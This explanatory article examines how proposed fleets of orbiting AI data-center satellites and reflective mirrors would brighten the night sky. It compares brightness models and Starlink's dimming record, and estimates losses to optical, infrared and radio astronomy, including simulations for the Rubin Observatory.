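The other half of SpaceX's fleet can't keep facing the Sun, because the Earth's bulge turns an orbit with a 30-degree tilt westward by about 6 degrees a day. SpaceX wrote in its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its January application, that it had chosen both kinds of orbit to maximize the time its satellites can generate solar power. That is hard to reconcile with the 30-degree orbits, where satellites at 700 km would be in shadow for between a quarter and just over a third of every circuit, all year round. According to Converge Digest, these orbits are also meant to help balance the computing load.

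From the ground, the satellites would look like a much denser Starlink, with larger satellites crossing the sky in many directions. They would cover large parts of the sky in the tropics and at temperate latitudes. At 50 degrees latitude they would rise no more than about 10 degrees above the horizon, and at 68 degrees they would never rise. Where both halves of the fleet are visible, Boley and colleagues compare the pattern to a pair of overalls rotating across the sky.

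The shells would also make the evening display last longer near the equator. The rings would be within 10 degrees of the western horizon by about 7:30 p.m., but some satellites in the shells would still be sunlit above that height until about 9. Later in the night, all the shell satellites in view would be in the Earth's shadow.

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026), a study of a large survey telescope in Chile, found that the sun-synchronous half of the satellites still causes more than its share of the damage. These satellites stay sunlit during twilight and the hours close to it, when many in the lower-tilt shells are already dark. The part of the sky they occupy shifts with the seasons and is separate from the shells' part only at some times of year.

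### Everywhere, every night?

*An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky*, a July Space.com article, stated that the ring would be visible from everywhere on Earth. This is geometrically correct because a ring that passes near both poles comes above the horizon at every latitude, so people couldn't avoid seeing it by moving somewhere remote.

"Every night" is only partly true. Near the equator, the rings would be in the western sky after every sunset. Farther away, they would appear every night in winter, but in summer they would be highest in daylight and low by the time the sky was dark, and the Arctic summer has no dark nights. "All night" would be wrong for most people. At midnight, between 50 degrees north and 50 degrees south, SpaceX's satellites would be in shadow or below the horizon. Only some of Blue Origin's highest satellites could still be visible, near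 the horizon, to people toward the edges of that range.

This also assumes that the satellites are bright enough to see. Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, simulated the view from Blacksburg, Virginia, 80 minutes after sunset, with 500,000 undimmed SpaceX satellites. The rings were brilliant. When he gave the satellites the brightness measured for SpaceX's dimmed Starlinks, the rings became scattered points, barely visible in the evening light.

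## How bright would the satellites be, and can they be dimmed?

Shane Ross's two simulations have the same satellites in the same places and differ only in how much sunlight each satellite reflects to the ground. None of the companies has published enough about its design for outsiders to calculate this properly, so astronomers have had to make assumptions. For the satellites SpaceX has filed for, their estimates range from about magnitude 1 to magnitude 7, a factor of 250 in brightness.

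### A matte ball in orbit

Boley and colleagues modeled each satellite as a matte ball with the same cross-section as SpaceX's satellite, 800 square meters. The ball scatters 20 percent of the sunlight that falls on it and produces no mirror-like flashes. They took the 20 percent figure from their earlier work on Starlink, in which a ball like this matched the average brightness of satellites observed in 2020 and 2021.

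Their formula for the magnitude V is:

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[ (2ζ / 3π²) × ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) ] + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ

The first number is the magnitude of the Sun. ζ is the share of light reflected times the cross-section, here 0.2 × 800 = 160 square meters. φ is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, in radians. It determines how much of the ball's lit side the observer sees, as with the phases of the Moon. R is the observer's distance from the satellite in meters, and kχ is the light lost in the air, about 0.15 magnitudes for a satellite overhead.

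At sunset, sunlight hits a satellite 1,000 km overhead at roughly a right angle to the line of sight, so the ball looks half lit. The φ term in the formula is then 1 and the expression in square brackets is 10.8, which gives a magnitude of −26.77 − 2.58 + 30 + 0.15, or about 0.8. That is about as bright as Altair, one of the fifteen brightest stars in the night sky.

The astronomers' limit is magnitude 7 for satellites up to 550 km and 7 + 2.5 log₁₀(height / 550 km) above that, which gives 7.65 at 1,000 km. A higher satellite looks fainter, but it also crosses the sky more slowly and so leaves more light on each part of a telescope's detector.

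The limit keeps satellites out of naked-eye view and stops a single streak from producing false copies of itself across the detector of a very sensitive telescope. The American Astronomical Society says that astronomers study objects many orders of magnitude fainter than the limit, so a satellite that meets it still spoils part of an image.

At 1,000 km the matte ball is 6.85 magnitudes brighter than the limit, so SpaceX would have to make it about 550 times dimmer. Satellites in lower orbits would need more dimming. At 575 km, among the shells SpaceX plans to fill first, the same ball would shine at magnitude −0.4 and have to be about 960 times dimmer. If the satellites have the larger area of 1,500 square meters that SpaceX has since mentioned, both dimming factors nearly double.

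The International Astronomical Union also asks companies to keep satellites below 600 km, where they spend more of the night in the Earth's shadow. Most of the proposed satellites would fly higher.

### More satellites than stars

Boley and colleagues used the matte ball to count how many satellites a person would see at 30 degrees latitude in midwinter. The table gives their results for tightly aligned rings, with the SpaceX and Blue Origin fleets at 6 p.m. and Cowboy Space's at 7 p.m. Both the satellite and star counts allow for light lost in the air.

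| In view and brighter than | Magnitude 0 | Magnitude 3 | Magnitude 5 | Magnitude 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 5,100 | 66,000 | 98,000 | 110,000 |
| Blue Origin | 280 | 4,400 | 7,100 | 7,700 |
| Cowboy Space | 320 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Stars | about 1 | 56 | 500 | 1,700 |

Under a moderately light-polluted sky, the faintest visible stars are roughly magnitude 5, and SpaceX's satellites would outnumber the visible stars by nearly 200 to 1. Under a very dark sky, where people can see stars down to magnitude 6, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. The paper's headline figure of 100 times more satellites than stars falls between these ratios. Scattering the orbital planes makes little difference to the totals.

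For the smaller fleets, the result depends more on where the observer stands. Cowboy Space's satellites would outnumber the stars by more than three to one at magnitude 5 but would only equal them at magnitude 6. The researchers assumed that all three companies' satellites would be 800 square meters. Cowboy Space has since given a larger size, which would make each of its satellites nearly five times as bright as in the table. Blue Origin hasn't published a size, so its row is a guess.

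The SpaceX numbers are somewhat too high for two reasons. The model includes every satellite in the company's updated layout, and limiting it to the licensed million would reduce 98,000 to about 82,000. The sky at that latitude is also still in twilight at 6 p.m., so the faintest satellites wouldn't be visible yet. Twilight would hide the faintest stars too, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between satellites and stars.

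Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, estimated that a person under a dark sky in Ontario can now see about 140 satellites at any moment during the hours around twilight.

### Brighter than the full Moon?

The July claim that the ring would outshine the full Moon depends on Reflect Orbital's mirrors. Based on these counts, all the SpaceX satellites in view would together be about a fifth as bright as the full Moon, assuming the satellites in each brightness range are near the middle of it. They would give as much light as about 25,000 stars of magnitude 0, or one object of magnitude −11, while the full Moon gives as much as about 120,000 such stars.

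Most of that light comes from the 61,000 satellites between magnitudes 0 and 3, and the table doesn't show how they are spread within that range. Even if every satellite were at the bright end of its range, the total would be less than three-quarters of a full Moon. With satellites of 1,500 square meters, the middle estimate rises to about two-fifths of a full Moon.

About 1,500 mirrors, each as bright as Venus, would supply the remaining four-fifths of the full Moon's light. In the model, about 9 percent of SpaceX's satellites are in view. If the same share of the 50,000 planned mirrors were in view, those roughly 4,500 mirrors alone would give more than twice the light of the full Moon.

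### A satellite with panels and radiators

Unlike a ball, a real satellite has flat solar panels that face the Sun, so at dusk people directly below see them almost edge-on. From some other directions, the panels can act as mirrors.

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) models these surfaces separately for nearly a million SpaceX satellites. Each modeled satellite has a body of 7 by 3.5 meters, white radiators with 110 square meters on each face, and a 400-kilowatt solar array of about 1,680 square meters, an area scaled up from Starlink's panels. The model also uses laboratory measurements of how Starlink's materials reflect light in different directions.

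Over a simulated year, about nine million streaks crossed the telescope's field of view. Most of the satellites were around magnitude 6, but a smaller group reached magnitude 2 to 4 when their panels reflected the Sun like a mirror. About 229,000 streaks, or 2.5 percent, were brighter than magnitude 2, and 84 percent were brighter than magnitude 7. The share brighter than the limit would be even higher, because the limit at these heights is between magnitude 7.2 and 7.65.

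Boley and colleagues write that the range of brightness in their model roughly matches this one, but the match holds only for the flashes, not for the typical satellite. The average matte ball in the SpaceX table is about magnitude 1.6, more than 50 times as bright as the usual satellite in the Rubin study, even though the Rubin satellite has a much larger area. Some of the gap may arise because the telescope avoids the sky near the horizon.

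A satellite of magnitude 6 is barely visible from a dark place and invisible from a city. Boley and colleagues' forecast that the ring would be easy to see even from light-polluted cities therefore depends on the matte-ball assumption or on flashes. There could be many flashes. If 2.5 percent of the satellites in view were brighter than magnitude 2 at any moment, that would be more than 2,000, compared with 56 stars brighter than magnitude 3.

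The Rubin study may also underestimate how bright the satellites would be, because it leaves out sunlight reflected onto them by the Earth. Caddy and Spitler (2025), in *Daytime Photometry of Starlink Satellites with the Huntsman Telescope Pathfinder*, measured Starlinks by day at a median of magnitude 3.6, about 11 times as bright as at twilight. They attributed most of the increase to light from the sunlit Earth below. A satellite orbiting above the terminator always has sunlit Earth to one side, so it would catch some of this light, though less than a satellite does at noon.

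Another uncertain assumption is that the panels would be tilted 20 degrees away from the Sun and toward the ground. Operators often point new panels slightly off the Sun because panels lose power with age and a new satellite has some to spare. But tilting them toward the ground sends their mirror-like reflection there too. Tilting them the other way would reduce power by the same amount, about 6 percent, and send most of the reflection into space. SpaceX could therefore avoid many of the brightest flashes in this study.

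In *Large or bright satellite constellations*, Hainaut (2026) tested assumed magnitudes of 7, 6 and 5 at a distance of 550 km for SpaceX's satellites, rather than calculating their brightness. Hainaut warned that 7 may be optimistic because a data center needs large panels and radiators.

The most alarming estimate comes from Marcy's *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*. Structures 4 km across, each generating 5 gigawatts, would look almost as wide as the Moon and shine at magnitude −5.5 to −7, brighter than Venus. Marcy started with a Starlink satellite, which has 105 square meters of panels and a magnitude of 6 to 7.5, and multiplied its brightness by 140,000 to match the larger area.

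That method is reasonable, and it works equally well for the satellites in the filings. An 800-square-meter satellite has about eight times the area of a Starlink, which makes it 2.2 magnitudes brighter, or about magnitude 4 to 5. That is close to the range in Hainaut's assumptions and the Rubin study, and much fainter than the chain of industrial objects that Marcy describes as visible in the daytime sky.

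### What SpaceX promises

In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX said that dimming was a "core design criterion" for the new satellites. The company aims for magnitude 7 or fainter once they are in operation. It added that the FCC has no power to regulate brightness. In November the agency agreed that effects on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, as Smith reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

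SpaceX's goal is magnitude 7, which it described as the threshold that the International Astronomical Union and others advocate, but the union wants satellites above 550 km to be fainter than that. A satellite at 1,000 km that exactly met SpaceX's goal would be 1.8 times as bright as the union's limit for that altitude.

To make the satellites fainter, SpaceX would shade or tilt the body, radiators and panels so that they reflect less light to the ground. It would also refine its computer models of how the satellites reflect light, which help engineers test a design before they build it. The company gave no figures for how much dimming it expects from these measures. Its plan to limit the number of orbital planes would help astronomers predict where the satellites will be, but would not make them fainter.

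One advantage of the dawn-dusk orbit is that the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite, so SpaceX could keep the body and radiators permanently in the shade of the solar panels. Light from the Earth would still reach them. Without shade, the radiators would be hard to darken, because a black coating would absorb sunlight and heat them. Shading would be harder to arrange in the 30-degree shells, where the direction of the Sun changes.

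### Starlink's record

SpaceX has been trying to dim its satellites since 2020, so its promise can be checked against its record. *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (Mallama and Cole, 2025) collects brightness measurements of each Starlink model and of rival fleets. The last column shows how bright the satellites would look if they were all 1,000 km away, which removes the effect of their different orbits.

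| Satellite | Height (km) | Average magnitude | Limit at that height | Average at 1,000 km distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V1.0 | 550 | 5.05 | 7.0 | 5.89 |
| Starlink VisorSat | 550 | 6.43 | 7.0 | 7.21 |
| Starlink V1.5 | 550 | 5.67 | 7.0 | 6.34 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 550 | 6.36 | 7.0 | 7.22 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 485 | 6.24 | 7.0 | 7.15 |
| Starlink V2 Mini, direct-to-cell | 350 | 5.16 | 7.0 | 6.47 |
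| OneWeb | 1,200 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.05 |

SpaceX has had more success dimming its satellites than critics sometimes acknowledge. The V2 Mini is more than four times as large as the first Starlinks, yet less than a third as bright from the same distance. It is also nearly 50 times fainter than a matte ball with the same area as its panels, which would be about magnitude 3 at 1,000 km.

SpaceX has still not met the brightness limit with any model. In April 2020 it said it would strive for magnitude 7 with Starlink. According to Boley and colleagues, the company has since moved away from that target because it considers it unrealistic. The March filing sets the same goal for a much larger satellite.

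SpaceX's VisorSats carried a sunshade that kept sunlight off the underside of the body, and were less than a third as bright as the V1.0. SpaceX dropped the shade from the next model, the V1.5, because it got in the way of the laser links between satellites, and the brightness more than doubled. The data center satellites would also depend on laser links.

The direct-to-cell satellites, which connect to ordinary phones, are another step back. Rayworth and colleagues found them nearly as bright as the original Starlinks. This is partly because they fly much lower, but the table shows they are also about twice as bright as other V2 Minis from the same distance.

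The newest large survey, by Rayworth and colleagues, used six cameras in Ontario to record the sky for 36 nights in late 2024, without aiming at particular satellites, and recorded 5,118 different objects. Starlinks exceeded the limit on about a quarter of the passes the cameras could have recorded, whereas the averages in the table suggest that most Starlinks are too bright most of the time.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The cameras began to miss satellites fainter than about magnitude 6.15, and many Starlinks fall between that and magnitude 7. These satellites exceed the brightness limit, but the cameras often missed them, so the one-quarter figure is a minimum.

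OneWeb, the French company Eutelsat's internet constellation, exceeded the limit on only about 6 percent of passes. Rayworth and colleagues take this as proof that current technology can make satellites dim enough. They point out that height alone can't explain the result, because some other satellites at similar heights are much brighter. But seen from the same distance, a V2 Mini is slightly fainter than a OneWeb satellite. OneWeb does better largely because its satellites are both faint and in a high orbit.

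This partly helps SpaceX, because most of its data centers would also fly higher than Starlink. At 1,000 km, an average V2 Mini would be almost exactly at the brightness limit. A data center satellite with eight times the area would be about eight times the limit, or fifteen times if it measures 1,500 square meters. Directly overhead, where satellites are closest, the gap would be 50% larger.

SpaceX would therefore have to make each square meter 8 to 15 times darker than it has managed with Starlink. That is far less than a factor of 550, but still a large improvement for a company that has made its latest Starlinks brighter. If Starlink-level dimming reduced the matte balls' light by the same factor of 50 in every direction, some 5,000 satellites would still be easily visible on a winter evening, at brighter than about magnitude 4, compared with 180 stars. Scientific American presented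 Ross's picture of a barely visible ring, which assumes Starlink-level dimming, as a best case.

Brightness can also change after launch. In *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*, Mallama (2026) tracked 34 VisorSats from 2021 to 2026 and found that they had brightened by 0.6 magnitudes, or about 70 percent. OneWeb's satellites faded by 0.4 magnitudes over the same period, and the V1.5 Starlinks showed no clear change. Mallama couldn't find the cause of the brightening or the fading, even after asking both companies. A data center satellite is supposed to last five years, so one that met the brightness limit at first might not meet it by the end of its life.

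### Climbing, tumbling and flashing

SpaceX's goal covers satellites in operation, but a fleet that replaces a fifth of its satellites every year always has many that are not operating. Satellites that are still climbing are closer to the ground and often hold their panels at a different angle. Rayworth and colleagues mostly missed these because public orbital data are usually unavailable in the first weeks after launch, so they regard their counts as a lower limit.

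Boley and colleagues assume a two-month climb when they estimate that 7 percent of the satellites would be in transit. SpaceX says Starlinks need one to three days for checks and then 15 to 17 days to climb. Even if the data centers climbed that fast and took two months to come down, about 4 percent would be in transit, or some 40,000 satellites from a full fleet.

Failed satellites can't control which way they face, so they may tumble. A tumbling panel of several hundred square meters would flash each time it reflected sunlight toward an observer. Boley and colleagues put Starlink's failure rate in orbit at about 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a fleet of a million. SpaceX told the FCC that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit.

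Both figures can be right. One includes every satellite that has ever failed, while the other includes only those still in orbit. Thin air drags a dead Starlink down from 550 km within a few years. The air at 1,000 km is far thinner, so dead data centers would accumulate. SpaceX plans to release its satellites at low altitude first, which should weed out those that fail early.

Working satellites can flash as well. The Iridium phone satellites of the 1990s were famous for the brief flares of sunlight that reflected off their flat antennas. In the Ontario survey, Starlinks appeared most often at the angles where flat surfaces act as mirrors, probably because of their large antennas. Darker materials reduce a satellite's steady glow but do little against such reflections, which depend mainly on its shape and orientation.

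Jangid and colleagues consider whether companies could turn their satellites' panels to keep flashes away from a particular telescope. They think this would help, but only for one company and one observatory at a time, and it might send the light to another observatory instead. The steady glow would remain because it comes from the satellites' size.

### The other companies

The other applicants have promised less. Blue Origin has given only a general assurance, and Scientific American reported that no company except SpaceX had publicized plans to dim its data centers.

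Blue Origin also has no constellation in orbit to judge it by. The nearest comparison is Amazon Leo, the internet constellation of Amazon, which Jeff Bezos also founded. Mallama, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites*, measured an average magnitude of 6.43 at the satellites' working height of 630 km. That is close to Starlink's level and nearly twice as bright as the limit.

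Starcloud and Cowboy Space would have to dim their satellites more than SpaceX would to reach the same brightness, because their satellites may be larger. With surfaces as dark as a V2 Mini's, Starcloud's 1,320-square-meter satellites would be about 13 times too bright at 1,000 km, and somewhat more at the lower altitudes where they would fly. Cowboy Space's would be nearly 40 times too bright.

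## What would astronomy lose?

A satellite that crosses a telescope's view during a long exposure leaves a bright streak, and software cannot recover what lay behind it. Every satellite in low Earth orbit is bright enough to leave a streak in a large telescope's images, even if it meets the magnitude 7 brightness limit, according to *Large or bright satellite constellations*, by Hainaut of the European Southern Observatory.

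Brighter satellites do more damage to images. Each pixel of a digital camera can hold a limited number of electrons, and the excess spills into neighboring pixels, widening the satellite's streak. In the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a bright streak also disturbs the tightly packed electronics, which produce false copies of the streak, known as ghost trails.

Satellites can spoil parts of an image that they never cross, because the air scatters some of their light across the sky. The exposure time needed for a faint object grows in proportion to the brightness of the sky. At the best sites, artificial light adds less than 1 percent to the sky's natural brightness, and adding 10 percent makes a site unfit for a leading observatory.

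### A simulated year at the Rubin Observatory

The Rubin Observatory photographs the sky in 30-second exposures, each covering an area as wide as seven full Moons. In a study published in October, Jangid and colleagues simulated 998,240 satellites in the orbits that SpaceX had described in March. The simulation covered a year of the telescope's planned schedule, with 108,011 exposures on 300 nights.

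The researchers first selected the exposures that pointed within 5 degrees of a satellite's path. They then tracked every satellite at ten moments during each exposure, discarded the satellites in the Earth's shadow and calculated how many electrons the others would deposit in each pixel.

They then removed a strip along each streak, 20 arcseconds wide for an ordinary streak and 100 for one that saturated the camera (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a satellite was brighter than magnitude 2, they discarded the full image from each chip it crossed, out of the camera's 189. A few very bright streaks in early Rubin images had ruined whole chips' images in this way.

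About 60,000 sunlit streaks crossed the telescope's view on an average night. Over the year, about a fifth of the exposures contained at least one streak, and on the worst nights more than 80 percent did. Most of the damage came around twilight, when the telescope takes a quarter of its exposures. Twilight exposures typically contained about 100 streaks and lost an average of 6.9 percent of their pixels, while the worst exposure of the year lost 96 percent.

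The other 82 percent of exposures lost nothing. Averaged over whole nights, the loss was usually below 5 percent, less than the roughly 10 percent that the Paranal Observatory, also in Chile, loses to bad weather. Jangid and colleagues describe satellites as one cause of lost observations among several, and not the main one. But unlike clouds, which come and go at random, the satellites would spoil the same hours every night.

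Launching fewer satellites would reduce the losses, but not proportionally. With a tenth as many satellites, the average twilight loss fell by two thirds, to 2.3 percent. Almost as many exposures suffered some loss, because an image with 100 streaks still had about ten, and a single very bright streak can ruin much of an image.

The study's test for saturation probably flags too many streaks, which would overstate the losses. Its model understates them by leaving out debris and satellites that are still climbing, and by assuming that astronomers know exactly where every satellite is.

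The study's most alarming finding is that, around twilight on a moonless night, the satellites brightened the whole sky by more than 1,000 percent over its natural level. Under a full Moon, the increase peaked at about 150 percent because moonlight had already brightened the sky. On both nights, the increase fell to nearly zero in the middle of the night, when most of the satellites were in the Earth's shadow.

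### A million satellites at magnitude 7

Hainaut's study, released in April, seems to contradict this. It found that light scattered from a million SpaceX satellites would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percent to the dark sky's brightness if each satellite was as faint as magnitude 7 at a distance of 550 km.

Hainaut adapted a formula that astronomers use to predict how much the Moon brightens the sky:

B = f(ρ) × I × 10^(−0.4kX₀) × (1 − 10^(−0.4kX))

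B is the added brightness at some point in the sky, and I is the satellite's light before it enters the atmosphere. The angle between the satellite and that point is ρ, and f describes how strongly air and dust scatter light through that angle. X₀ and X are the amounts of air toward the satellite and toward the point, in units of the amount straight overhead. The light lost per unit of air, k, is 0.125 magnitudes. For a telescope pointing straight up, the last bracket comes to 0.11, so about a ninth of the light is available for scattering. The formula reproduced the brightness of a moonlit sky.

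The table shows results for well after sunset, when the Sun is 21 degrees below the horizon. The lower figure in each range is for a telescope pointing straight up, and the higher one is for a telescope pointing 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side.

| Magnitude of each satellite at 550 km | 7 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light scattered by the air, as a share of the dark sky | 0.1–0.2% | 0.3–0.4% | 0.7–0.9% |
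| Direct light of the satellites, averaged over that part of the sky | 0.6–1.5% | 1.5–3.8% | 3.7–9.5% |
| Share of a Rubin image lost | 1–3% | 39–100% | 100% |

Direct light from satellites most affects spectrographs, which spread light into its colors. They often can't distinguish a passing satellite from the star or galaxy under study, so the satellite's light mixes in unnoticed.

Even at magnitude 7, the streaks would be a serious problem for some telescopes. Hainaut also simulated a more conventional camera at Paranal, taking five-minute exposures of a patch of sky a fifth as wide as the full Moon. On average, 4 to 12 satellites crossed each image and spoiled 6 to 16 percent of it. Further dimming wouldn't help much, because the camera would still detect the streaks. Hainaut concluded that the total number of satellites in orbit should stay below about 100,000, even if every one meets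 the brightness limit.

### Why the two studies differ

The 1,000 percent and 0.2 percent figures measure different things. Jangid and colleagues added up the direct light of every satellite in view and spread it evenly over the sky. But the Rubin camera would record each satellite as a streak, so most of that light would fall on pixels the study had already counted as lost. Only light scattered by the air would brighten the rest of the image.

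A rough comparison with the Moon gives an estimate of the scattered light. The full Moon makes a dark sky about 40 times brighter. Satellites that add 1,000 percent to a dark sky give about a fortieth as much light as the full Moon, so their scattered light would roughly double the background. That increase of about 100 percent is a tenth of the headline figure, but it would still stop any observation that needs a dark sky.

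It is also several hundred times what Hainaut found at magnitude 7, and much of the remaining gap comes from the assumed brightness. At the same distance, a typical satellite in the Rubin study is at least eight times as bright as one of magnitude 7, and those that flash are 50 to 300 times as bright. The rest comes mainly from the time of night and the satellites' positions. The Rubin figure is a twilight peak, with SpaceX's rings high in the sky. Hainaut used a later hour and spread the sun-synchronous satellites all around the Earth instead of keeping them above the terminator. That arrangement probably gives too little light in twilight and too much late at night.

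For lost pixels, Hainaut's estimate is the higher one. Hainaut estimates that satellites at magnitude 6 would ruin between 39 percent and all of a Rubin image, while Jangid and colleagues, who assume brighter satellites, estimate a loss of 7 percent of an average twilight exposure. The figures differ because Hainaut counts the whole image as lost when a satellite is bright enough to cause ghost trails, while Jangid and colleagues remove only a strip or a few chips. Jangid and colleagues model the camera in more detail, so their figure is probably more accurate, although it may not fully account for ghost trails.

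If SpaceX meets its goal of magnitude 7, the background sky will hardly change, and astronomers will mainly lose data to streaks. If the satellites are as bright as the Rubin team assumes, astronomers will also lose the dark sky around twilight.

The mirrors are much worse. According to Hainaut, the 5,000 mirrors Reflect Orbital plans for 2030 would brighten the dark sky by 20 to 30 percent, and the 50,000 planned for 2035 would brighten it by 200 to 300 percent. Even the first 36 would scatter slightly more light than a million data center satellites of magnitude 7. These figures assume no mirror points its beam at the observatory. Hainaut had to guess how much light would stray outside the beam, because the company hasn't published the specifications.

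### The rest of the night

From most observatories, satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are out of sight around midnight, so the American Astronomical Society overstated the problem when it told the FCC that Starcloud's satellites would leave streaks at all hours. But a satellite in the Earth's shadow isn't completely dark if the Moon is up.

Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues measured this effect for the first time in *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (September 2026). In June 2025, they tracked the International Space Station from Sydney with a 0.6-meter telescope on nights around the full Moon. They detected the station by moonlight alone 147 times, at a median magnitude of 12, which is about 250 times too faint for the naked eye. Much of the light had reached the station after reflecting off the moonlit Earth below.

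The researchers then tested a computer model against the measurements and applied it to the planned data centers. They concluded that moonlit satellites, even the largest designs, are unlikely to cause problems for the Rubin Observatory. Their own telescope could detect the station because it tracked the station across the sky. A survey telescope follows the stars, so the station would cross any one point in the image in about a hundredth of a second and leave very little light there.

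Caddy and colleagues appear to have counted this dilution twice, which makes their margin of safety too large. If it is counted once, the station's streak would still be about 70 times too faint for a 15-second Rubin exposure. SpaceX's satellites would be smaller and higher, so their streaks would be fainter still. Only a structure kilometers across, like the one in an early Starcloud proposal, would come near the limit. The middle of the night should therefore stay usable for visible-light astronomy at most observatories.

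### Asteroids and other losses

Asteroids that stay mostly inside the Earth's orbit never appear far from the Sun in the sky, so telescopes have to look for them in twilight, low above the horizon where the Sun has just set or is about to rise. Some of these asteroids could one day hit the Earth. The satellites would be brightest and most numerous during those same hours, and the color filters astronomers usually use for this search are among those in which Jangid and colleagues found the largest increase in background light.

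Losses also add up over repeated observations. The Rubin survey typically needs six observations to confirm a new object in the solar system. If each observation had a 7 percent chance of falling on a lost pixel, about a third of objects would miss at least one of the six. Many could be observed again on a later night, and the study doesn't estimate how many asteroids would go undiscovered. A stellar flare that lasts an hour may appear in only one image, so if a streak covered it there, the flare would never be detected.

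Satellite streaks affect wide surveys more than telescopes aimed at a single star, because a large field catches more of them. For the same reason, large sensitive cameras in low orbit are at risk. Near the poles the rings never set completely, and Boley and colleagues warn that the rings could interfere with optical, infrared and radio experiments in Antarctica.

### Heat

Data center satellites shed their heat as infrared light. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts this at 100 kilowatts per satellite and calls it a "major headache" for infrared astronomy. SpaceX's satellites could give off more than twice as much. They would still emit infrared light in the Earth's shadow, because a satellite that keeps computing stays warm.

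Nobody seems to have published a simulation of the effect, and the two main studies of streaks from SpaceX's satellites leave it out. By a rough calculation, a 200-square-meter radiator at 60°C, seen face-on from 1,000 km, would be more than 2,000 times as bright as Vega, one of the brightest stars, at a wavelength of 10 micrometers. Many infrared telescopes observe near that wavelength.

The American Astronomical Society fears that the combined glow of Starcloud's 88,000 satellites could blind sensitive infrared telescopes. For telescopes on the ground, individual satellites crossing the view are probably a greater threat than the combined glow. Even with SpaceX's full fleet in orbit, radiators of this size would cover only about a millionth of the sky, and the air and the telescope itself already glow at these wavelengths.

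Many telescopes also switch to infrared observations when the Moon is bright, because moonlight hardly affects them. At longer infrared wavelengths, switching would do little to avoid interference from satellites that glow with their own heat.

### Radio noise

Radio telescopes work day and night, so they would lose observing time whenever the satellites were above the horizon. Because the companies plan to communicate mainly by laser, radio astronomers worry more about stray signals from the satellites' electronics than about deliberate transmissions.

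*Quiet Skies Report* (2025) traces these signals to fast digital circuits and to power supplies that switch on and off rapidly. Both produce radio waves, which leak out through cables and the satellite's structure. The waves can appear at almost any frequency, including those that radio astronomers use. A data center satellite would consist largely of such circuits and power supplies.

Stray radio signals from Starlink satellites already interfere with radio astronomy. *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (2025) describes the largest survey of these signals in the frequency range of SKA-Low, a huge array of antennas under construction in Western Australia. International rules protect radio astronomy in only 3.7 percent of that range, and researchers have detected stray satellite signals even in the protected part.

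At higher frequencies, from 1 to 26 gigahertz, *SNIFFLES I* (2026) found that satellites already affect observations significantly. It cites a projected loss of about 15 percent of the data in the affected bands and warns that telescopes will increasingly be unable to avoid pointing near satellites. Pointing away from them only partly helps, because a radio telescope also picks up strong signals from well outside the direction it points.

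None of these measurements comes from a data center satellite. Such a satellite would use far more power than a Starlink, but its radio noise would depend on how well its builders shielded it. *Quiet Skies Report* suggests that builders test for stray signals over a wider range of frequencies, and at lower levels, than they usually do. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether a million data centers would be a nuisance to radio astronomy or end some kinds of observation.

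### What SpaceX offers

In March SpaceX said it had begun working with NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Rubin Observatory on ways to predict and avoid interference from infrared light and from the lasers that link its satellites. For radio, it promised to continue its partnership with the NSF and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory. The FCC already requires satellite companies to negotiate agreements with the NSF to protect radio astronomy, and SpaceX was among the first to complete one, as the American Astronomical Society acknowledged in January.

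In a May letter to the FCC, the company promised to send its backup radio transmissions, which use the high-frequency Ka band, in narrow beams that spill little energy to the sides. That should limit interference from deliberate signals, but it doesn't address stray radio noise from the computers, which is the larger worry. Predicting where satellites will be could help an infrared telescope avoid a few of them, but it doesn't reduce the heat they give off.

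### Can astronomers work around it?

The simplest defense is to point the telescope somewhere else. If SpaceX kept its satellites in tight rings, astronomers would know which parts of the sky to avoid. Jangid and colleagues suggest looking east in the evening and west before dawn, away from the sunlit satellites. They didn't test how much of the Rubin survey this strategy would save, and it would rule out twilight searches for asteroids near the Sun.

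Boley and colleagues consider this defense impractical if the companies let their orbital planes spread out, and rings from several fleets would also hinder it. SpaceX's 30-degree shells add satellites outside the rings in any case.

Dodging individual satellites is harder still. John Barentine, the astronomer who warned about the mirrors in July, considered closing a camera's shutter whenever a satellite passes, but worried that with a million satellites it "would be closed more than it would be open" (Pultarova, *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, 2026). The Rubin simulation's results support this, at least for twilight. With 100 streaks in a 30-second exposure, a new satellite would enter the view about three times a second, and the shutter would never open. Jangid and colleagues think dodging works only for up to a few thousand bright satellites.

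Changing the observing schedule had mixed results in the researchers' simulation. With an older version of the Rubin schedule, the average twilight loss was 7.7 percent instead of 6.9, but fewer exposures contained a satellite brighter than magnitude 2. Neither schedule was designed to account for satellites. A schedule that did so could probably do better, though it would leave fewer twilight hours for asteroid searches.

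Software already finds streaks in Rubin images and removes them before astronomers combine many exposures of the same patch of sky. Other exposures fill the gap for a galaxy that will look the same next month, but they can't restore a brief event that appeared only once. Streaks too faint for the software to find can distort the measured brightness of a star or galaxy without anyone noticing.

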